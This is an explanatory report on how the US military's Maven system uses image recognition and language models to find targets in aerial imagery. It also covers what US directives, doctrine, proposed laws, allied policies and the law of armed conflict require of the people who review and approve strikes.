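# Human judgement and caution in military AI systems that find targets in aerial imagery

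## How AI finds targets in aerial images, and where people decide

Armed forces use image-recognition software to search drone video and satellite pictures for things they may want to attack, such as a tank or a rocket launcher under a camouflage net. The software marks an object on a screen and labels it. People then have to decide whether the label is right, whether the law permits an attack and whether an attack is worth making. Caution here means the care they take before they accept the software's label or act on it. An image analyst, a targeting officer, a legal adviser and a commander share this work. All are operators of the system in the broad sense, but they look at different material and each can stop a different step.

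The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 as a tool for searching drone video. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, the software that people across the US military now use to find targets and plan strikes.

### Too much video to watch

US drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes cameras that outnumbered trained analysts and round-the-clock footage that nobody reviewed. According to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, teams of three watched the video, and much of it went unwatched. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of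 the company's images. That is a vendor's figure, and not every image needs study, but there were too few analysts.

On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that created Project Maven, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team's first task was to build software that would detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against ISIS and raise alerts. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that nobody was giving an AI control of the launch button. That July, the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the team would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually be able to do two or three times as much work, and said that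 AI would not be "selecting a target" in combat any time soon.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the first field trial. The team got its algorithms running on drone footage in Somalia by the end of 2017, but the special operators there found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later changed their minds with a contractor's help. During one raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, though more than half of its detections at that stage were wrong.

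*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 employees of Google, an early partner, signed a letter of protest in 2018. Google then let its contract lapse. Palantir, a data-integration company, built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System. From 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested it for targeting, and the project began to train models on satellite photographs, since satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam. In 2022 the corps used Maven to send the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", each with a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The vague name and coordinates helped Washington avoid appearing to fight Russia directly. Kraus writes that the corps sent 267 of these points on the busiest day.

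### What the software works on, and what people see

Four kinds of imagery matter most. Drone cameras film continuously, usually at a slant, so an analyst can follow a vehicle as it moves. Optical satellites take sharp still pictures from above but need daylight and a clear sky. Infrared sensors detect heat, which makes a running engine visible at night. Synthetic aperture radar sends out its own pulses and builds a picture from the echoes. It works through cloud and darkness, but its images look little like photographs and take training to read.

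To build recognition software, people outline and name objects in many images, and engineers use these images to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its own internal settings until it can mark similar objects in new pictures. For each object it finds, the network produces a box, a label and a numerical score. A related technique, change detection, compares a new picture with older ones of the same place and flags the differences. The Air Force bought work on change detection in 2018 under a separate programme called VIGILANT 2.

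The Pentagon calls Maven's image-recognition component automated target recognition, or Maven ATR. The Maven Smart System is the map that displays what Maven ATR finds, along with much other information. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed the map from 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS. A yellow box marks a possible target, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Users can also call up data from other sensors on the same screen, or see which aircraft and launchers are nearby. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which draws on interviews with the system's users and developers, explains that the display also varies with the user's role and security clearance. An analyst and a firing unit may therefore see rather different displays of the same object.

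### One launcher, from image to strike

Suppose a drone films a long truck with a boxy frame on its back, parked beside a farmhouse. In exercises that Probasco describes, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps practice the steps that would follow. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out the unlawful ones, rank the rest by priority, assign them to units and fire.

No person takes part in the first step. The network draws a box around the truck and labels it a rocket launcher because of how it looks. The box doesn't show who owns the truck, whether it works, or who is asleep in the house.

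An image analyst then opens the highlighted frame. The analyst can play back the video, look for the truck in infrared or radar, and check last month's pictures of the farm, then confirm, correct or reject the label, or request images from another sensor. If the truck is really a crane, the analyst should catch the mistake at this stage.

If the analyst confirms the find, a targeting officer can nominate the truck, which means proposing it as a possible target before anyone has fully checked or approved it. The officer has to build a case in a file that covers the truck's location, function and value to the enemy, with the image as one item. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, the US standard for developing targets, sets out the structure of this file, called an electronic target folder, and includes a sample checklist. An officer who cannot complete the file can decline to nominate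 the truck.

The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* puts vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation after nomination, in that order. During vetting, analysts compare the identification with other intelligence, perhaps intercepted radio traffic or the known positions of rocket units, and can send it back if the evidence is thin or contradictory. Validation is a check on whether the attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and with the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may shoot.

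Staff also compare the location with the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals. NATO's governing council decides what goes on the list, under the alliance's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). Germany attached a note to the doctrine saying that some places are listed for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place does not always break the law. Assuming that an unlisted place is a lawful target is more dangerous than assuming that the law protects every listed one. No list will include every farmhouse, and buildings change their use. The school that US forces hit in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 stood in a former military complex, according to press accounts cited by Pigman.

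A legal adviser then reviews the file, including the estimate of civilian harm and the proposed weapon. The adviser applies three rules of the law of armed conflict.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
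- **Precautions:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means and timing that limit the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A working enemy launcher easily qualifies, but a family living next to it does not. Cullen (2026) notes in *Rules of engagement* that the principle of distinction is widely accepted but its application is often disputed. The adviser can object or suggest a smaller warhead or a later hour, but in US practice the commander decides.

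The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, sees the target, the advice and the options for striking, and can approve, refuse, wait or ask for more. Maven supplies many of the options. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS summarises, a user selects a detection, compares the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the attack. The targeting cycle in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the main US targeting doctrine, places the analysis of weapons before the commander's decision. This order matters because the danger to the farmhouse depends on which weapon will land beside it.

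Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those hand-overs wasted time, but they also tended to bring the detection to a new person. When the work is done on a single screen, that benefit remains only if the unit still assigns the stages to different people.

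The crew that fires has the last chance to refuse. They can hold fire if the truck has driven off or children have come out of the house. After a strike, analysts study new images for damage and can store their assessment in Maven.

A launcher that can leave within minutes may be gone before staff finish a full planning process. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting* has separate chapters on deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, and dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for that. For dynamic targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff use a sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The legal duties stay the same, but a handful of people may carry them out in one room, and one officer may fill two or three of the roles. Allies do not all describe the sequence the same way, and Italy recorded in NATO's 2016 doctrine that, for dynamic targets,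 positive identification belongs in the "fix" step.

### Language models and autonomous weapons

Public argument about Maven often confuses image recognition with two other technologies. One is the large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude then powered Maven's language functions. An analyst can ask a question in plain English and get a summary of documents, a pattern drawn from thousands of earlier detections, or a draft course of action. Users have reportedly also had it rank targets. These functions come after image recognition, so if the image software has mistaken a crane for a launcher, a language model working from its detections can repeat the mistake in a fluent summary and give the crane a priority as a target.

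The Pentagon has since told its vendors to remove Claude from their military work, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. NATO (2026) says its own version of Maven can run other models, including ones from Mistral and Meta.

Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human choice. Maven, by contrast, is a decision-support system. It informs and recommends, but a person has to order the strike. US policy also recognises semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found them.

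These lines are clearer on paper than in practice. According to Cullen, Cukor held from the start that people must make the final targeting decisions. But Gen. Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and predicted that all of it would become automated. Kraus concludes from Manson's reporting that machine detections let people take a smaller part in targeting, which narrows the gap between assistance and automation. The worry is fair because a human decision is what separates Maven from an autonomous weapon, and that difference becomes very small if the person at the screen accepts whatever appears in a yellow box.

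### How widely the system is in use

Maven has spread quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five regional and functional commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A senior official told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the whole Marine Corps gained access. NATO bought its version in March 2025 (NCIA, 2025, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*), and that version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026.

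Some figures for targets describe capacity, and others describe strikes. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. US forces have actually hit fewer than 5,000 a day. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and over 2,000 in the first 96 hours. By Stanley's count in September, they hit 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Officials credit Maven with helping to strike these targets, but that does not necessarily mean its image software found them. Many fixed sites were probably in American files long before the war.

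The number of people per target has fallen. In its exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to reach 1,000 decisions in an hour.

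## What the official rules require, and of whom

No public US policy specifies how many people must look at a target, or for how long, so the pace that Army leaders hope to reach would not break any numerical limit. The official texts require "appropriate" judgement and "appropriate" care, and commanders, programme managers and lawyers must decide what is appropriate for a given system.

### Judgement, care and caution

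The main text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. It requires the armed services to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

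A programme office can meet the design provision by building a screen that lets an officer examine the picture, even if no officer ever does. Only the conduct provision requires anyone to be careful. The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not judgement or care. The rules about displays give those two terms some meaning. Displays must make clear what the operator has to do and what the system will do, and must show the system's status. Relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the data sources. For a yellow box on a map, this should mean at least that a user can tell a raw machine detection from one that an analyst has confirmed.

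Five principles govern the Pentagon's use of AI in general. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that people should exercise appropriate levels of judgement and remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems. When the secretary of defense adopted the five principles on 21 February 2020, the first required personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", adding care to the board's wording, and dropped outcomes from the list of what they are responsible for. The other four concern bias, traceability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. The directive includes the text of all five.

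Neither the directive nor the principles use the word "caution", which is only a convenient summary of judgement and care. The word does appear in the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved without announcement in April 2026. Bloomberg News read the doctrine, and NDTV's syndicated copy of its report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a passage under which the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The quoted words include no method for avoiding it.

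### Who has to comply

The directive binds the whole Pentagon, including the armed services, the Joint Staff, the defence agencies and the combatant commands that run operations. It does not bind Palantir or any other supplier directly, so its requirements apply to them only through contracts. The heads of the armed services and of Special Operations Command must ensure that weapons meet the design standard and receive a legal review, and must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement when using them. Combatant commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, and with its operators' training.

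The duty of care falls on people who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it. That clearly covers a commander who approves a strike and the crew that fires. It probably doesn't cover the image analyst who confirms that a truck is a launcher. The directive's glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and the analyst operates neither. The targeting officer who assembles the target folder and the lawyer who reads it are probably not covered either.

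It is odd that the directive's rule about personal care begins to apply only after a mistake has passed through most of the steps to the commander, since the analyst is the person best placed to notice if the truck is really a crane. The 2020 principles formally close this gap because they cover all "DoD personnel" and all AI capabilities, but they are vaguer than the directive. For example, they don't specify how many sensors an analyst should consult before confirming a box.

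### Whether image software counts as a weapon

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones without missiles, and systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven's image-recognition software does not fire weapons, so at first sight the directive does not cover it.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy for acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, and for "cuing potential targets to operators". The quoted phrase is a fair description of what Maven ATR does when it draws a box. But the clause lists functions that a weapon system may have and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator keeps control over the choice of targets. It does not make every program that cues targets a weapon system. It therefore matters what counts as part of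 a weapon system. For this, the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel that they require to be self-sufficient.

The directive can cover the same software in one use and not in another. Suppose an armed drone carries the software, which draws a box around the truck, and the remote pilot selects the truck and fires. The drone, its missile and the software form a semi-autonomous weapon system, so the directive applies. Now suppose the software scans satellite pictures on a server, an analyst adds one detection to a target folder, and an aircraft strikes two days later. The aircraft could have flown the same mission with coordinates from any other source, so on the ordinary reading the directive covers at most the aircraft and its weapons, and not the software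 that detected the target.

The Pentagon's one-screen demonstrations of Maven fall between these cases. One can argue that detecting a target, pairing it with a launcher and firing are steps in a single system that includes a weapon. General Donahue would presumably accept that, since he agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. One can also argue that Maven is separate from the launchers, because they work without it and it displays a great deal unrelated to launching. The Pentagon describes such tools as decision support, which fits the second argument better.

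Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also notes that companies now sell AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to a commander, and that it is unclear where these agents belong among the Pentagon's definitions. The article adds that autonomy may in future lie less in any single weapon than in a network that connects many of them. A rule written for individual weapon systems will fit such a network poorly.

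If Maven counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system, the directive's provisions on judgement, care, displays, legal review and testing all apply to it. The directive's best-known safeguard, approval by senior Pentagon officials, would still not apply, because purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must give approval before formal development, and three must do so again before the services put the weapons into use.

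If Maven does not count, its users still have to follow the AI principles, the targeting doctrine and the law of war, including the duty to verify a target. Congress has added further requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the act for 2026 orders a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and requires assessments of all major AI systems by January 2028. A system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, a number Maven easily exceeds. Congress set no performance thresholds, so the Pentagon will largely decide what counts as a satisfactory assessment.

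### How much judgement is "appropriate"

American officials deliberately left the required level of human judgement flexible. In a 2016 statement summarised by Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security's own list of factors includes the weapon's function, the time available to engage and how the system might fail. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, takes the requirement to mean human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not think it requires manual control. On her reading, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

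The looseness makes most sense for weapons that must react faster than people can. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds, so a rule that an officer study each incoming missile for a full minute would leave no time to stop it. The staff who plan a strike on a warehouse may have a week, and a minimum short enough for the ship would be far too lax for them. The directive already makes some allowance for this. It exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks from senior approval, provided that they fire at objects and not at people.

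Critics object that the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgement sets no minimum, so nobody can fail it. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Just Security likewise finds no formal or agreed one. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch, ask instead for "meaningful human control", and Bloomberg's report describes the Pentagon's standard as far short of that. Control is a stronger requirement than judgement, because a person can exercise judgement once, at launch, and have no control afterwards. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", as Just Security also points out, so changing the phrase would not by itself establish how long an analyst should examine an image.

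For image-based targeting, the critics have the better case. Those who argue for flexibility point out that weapons and situations differ, but that is a better reason to set several minimums than to set none. The Pentagon could, for example, require two people to examine images from two sensors before any strike planned a day or more ahead, and exempt missile defence. A minimum for dynamic targets would be harder to set, because the time available ranges from seconds to hours and nobody knows in advance how long it will be.

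The firmest requirement in the current text is in its definitions. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select an individual target or a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so an officer cannot approve every launcher of a certain type and let the software find them. Some cases are still unclear. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

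The directive requires very little for selection, which it defines as identifying a target for engagement. An officer who clicks on a yellow box has done that, whether after ten minutes of study or two seconds. The quick click may still fall short of "appropriate care", but the directive contains nothing that would help a superior decide whether it does.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

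The new doctrine is the latest edition of the joint targeting publication. An earlier update dates from September 2024, but only the 2018 version is publicly available. Joint doctrine is authoritative for US forces, although a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. It applies to targeting as a whole, so it does not have the directive's scope problem. A detection on an analyst's screen is part of targeting whether or not the screen is part of a weapon.

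According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages describe a future direction, and nothing in the report suggests that they authorise such systems today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical.

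An officer who has to initiate an attack needs a reason to act, so nothing happens if the evidence is poor or the officer is tired. If the officer's role changed to monitoring, the officer would instead need a reason to object, and under those same conditions the attack would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. The same level of attention from the same person would therefore give less protection to whoever is in the farmhouse.

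Other passages are more cautious. An appendix on automation says it "is not a replacement for human thinking" and makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use. The doctrine also says that relying solely on AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The Joint Staff said a stronger focus on limiting civilian harm was one of the revision's two main changes. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the Minab school strike, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflects lessons from the war.

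The doctrine gives AI a role in checking targets as well as finding them, since software may compare data from several platforms to corroborate what one of them has collected. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could reduce mistakes, for instance by checking each proposed target against a public source such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This seems sensible, because it directs the reviewer to cases where the evidence conflicts. Automatic corroboration is riskier, because if the reviewer sees only that two sources agree, and the same kind of software interpreted both, the agreement may be weak evidence.

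### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's four aims of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

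The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment." Its provisions on assurance require AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and require agencies to test it. Its provisions on accountability make commanders answerable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, but do not mention mistaken targets. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, which could help analysts if the lessons are specific enough. The president also rescinded a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance, which had set minimum practices, including human oversight, for high-impact uses of AI in national security. That guidance had therefore provided some safeguards for systems that are not weapons.

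None of this obliges the Pentagon to weaken the directive, but the surrounding instructions favour speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of imperfect alignment. A week after the presidential memorandum, the office of Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth a letter warning that a hurried update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Gallego asked how the new text would guard against errors by autonomous weapons, by semi-autonomous weapons, and by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". He listed the recommendations separately, which suggests he did not think the two weapons categories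 included them.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the new directive quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Congress should know which, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Later acts require yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys, and written notice whenever the deputy secretary waives the senior reviews for an urgent military need. None of these requirements gives Congress a veto.

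### The defence bill for 2027

Both armed services committees have tried to add their own rules to the defence bill for 2027. The Senate committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. Their bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without such judgment. But it would also make it policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable.

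The bill would make a small change that matters to image analysts. Before prototyping or formal development, an under secretary would have to verify that the design allows "commanders, operators, and analysts" to exercise judgement. The directive mentions only commanders and operators, as does the bill's second check, before the military fields the system.

The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels", but its two levels describe degrees of danger and do not prescribe how much judgement either requires. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. An AI capability that is not a weapon is at level 2 if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its designated mission. Harm to civilians is not a separate test, so software that keeps mistaking cranes for launchers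 might reach level 2, but only because its errors would severely affect its mission.

The scope of the Coons-Reed bill is also unclear. It applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" in general, which sounds broad enough to cover Maven, but its list of exceptions repeats the directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems. This is awkward because the list is supposed to contain categories of autonomous weapon systems, which such systems cannot be. A lawyer could argue that the exception excludes image-scanning software from the bill or that it excludes nothing.

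The version the Senate committee approved on 10 June is more concrete. As Liang describes it, operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), commanders would exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. But a commander can be fully responsible for a strike without having exercised any judgement about it.

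The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and terminate the use of force. It applies to autonomous systems and "artificial intelligence-enabled systems". That wording covers decision-support software more clearly than the Senate text does. Naming a person for each strike would be useful even without a definition of "appropriate".

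Neither text was law in early December. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, records that the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version on 23 July. Work on a negotiated bill was under way, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that in a 3 December memo the Pentagon still planned to work with Congress that month on legal authorities for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

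### Allied and United Nations wordings

America's allies use similar wording but apply it to more kinds of system. NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in October 2021, contain the American phrase almost unchanged. Allies are to develop and use AI applications with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and clear human responsibility must apply. Because the principles cover AI applications in general, they apply to NATO's own version of Maven whether or not it counts as a weapon. However, they are a political commitment, and soldiers on an allied staff remain subject to their national law and orders.

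Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon live or by setting limits in advance. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI across British defence, so it also covers decision support. It requires each defence organisation to have a senior officer who answers for responsible AI. A British analyst works under the same rulebook whether or not the software is part of a weapon, which is simpler than the American arrangement. Neither the 2022 policy nor JSP 936 sets a minimum level of human attention.

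At the United Nations, the dispute has been over whether to have binding rules at all. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft that the experts had been working on. As a compromise, the draft combined "human judgement", the American term, with "human control", the campaigners' term, and tied both to context. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but left its legal status open.

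The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a treaty remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

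Even a strong treaty might not affect Maven much, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. An officer who orders each strike from a screen has intervened, however briefly. But the law of war already applies to every strike, whatever part the software played in it.

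## The legal duty to verify a target

Attackers must verify a target whether the lead came from an informant, a pilot or a yellow box on Maven's map. The main written source of this duty is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 sets a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and more specific duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, such as a hospital has, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. If it later becomes apparent that the target is protected, attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

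When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that these duties could realistically fall only on senior commanders. The prevailing view is now much wider, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire without orders, provided the person has some discretion over how the attack proceeds. A targeting officer who builds the case for striking a truck therefore probably counts as planning an attack. It is less clear whether an image analyst who only confirms a label does too, but a commander cannot escape the duty by leaving the checking to the analyst. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical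 means to identify targets.

Sari divides verification into four tasks. For the truck beside the farmhouse, someone has to gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the truck is legally a military objective, and confirm that the vehicle about to be hit is the one in the file. The duty concerns this particular truck. Even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, someone still has to establish whether the long shape in the image is a launcher or a lorry.

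Verification also continues until the attack. Headquarters staff may validate a target folder weeks before anyone fires, but they are assessing a description. Sari argues that the duty is complete only when someone connects that description to the actual object, which soldiers call positive identification. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

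### Doubt, and what binds the United States

The United States has not joined the Protocol, which more than 170 states have ratified. It is still subject to customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. It accepts that these rules include a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that the United States generally accepts the Protocol's main targeting provisions as customary law. For many years it made an exception for the rule on doubt.

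The Protocol contains two versions of that rule. Under Article 50, attackers must consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Under Article 52, if attackers doubt whether the enemy is using an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, for military action, they must presume that it is not. This presumption clearly covers the farmhouse but may not cover the truck. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption does not cover means of transport. Schmitt and Schauss think that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects outside the presumption.

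The Pentagon's Law of War Manual originally denied, in its 2015 text, that customary law contained any such presumption. It warned that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position on 31 July 2023. The manual now says that commanders and other decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon described this as a legal duty and does not appear to have revised the passage since. A footnote adds that the presumption does not subject combat to courtroom rules of evidence.

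The American wording is broader than the treaty's because it covers every object, including the truck, and applies from the start, not only once doubt arises. Nasu and Watts object that it requires soldiers to treat their surroundings as entirely civilian until they can prove otherwise, and they consider the rule's customary status unsettled. In another post in the same series, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer who used to advise on US targeting argues that some doubt almost always exists and that the manual gives legal advisers no way to tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise found the change legally significant but confusing to implement. It is also unclear whether a machine's label alone is enough "information" to overcome the presumption.

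The same revision added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to the Pentagon's summary in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The first example is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind the assessment. For a machine detection, that should include checking how often the software is wrong.

### "Feasible" precautions and the reasonable commander

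States usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. An early draft of the Protocol included alternative wording under which attackers "shall ensure" that their targets were military objectives, but the negotiators rejected it as unrealistic. An attacker who makes a serious effort and still hits the wrong building has therefore not necessarily broken the rule.

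Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a precaution as feasible, and therefore obligatory, if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or real targets that escape. This test is useful, but it is looser than the ordinary meaning of "practically possible". A second look at a truck may be possible but not obligatory if the commander gives enough weight to speed.

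What is feasible also depends on equipment. A platoon under fire may have only binoculars, but an analyst who can call up infrared or radar images of the truck on the same screen will find it hard to argue that checking them was not feasible.

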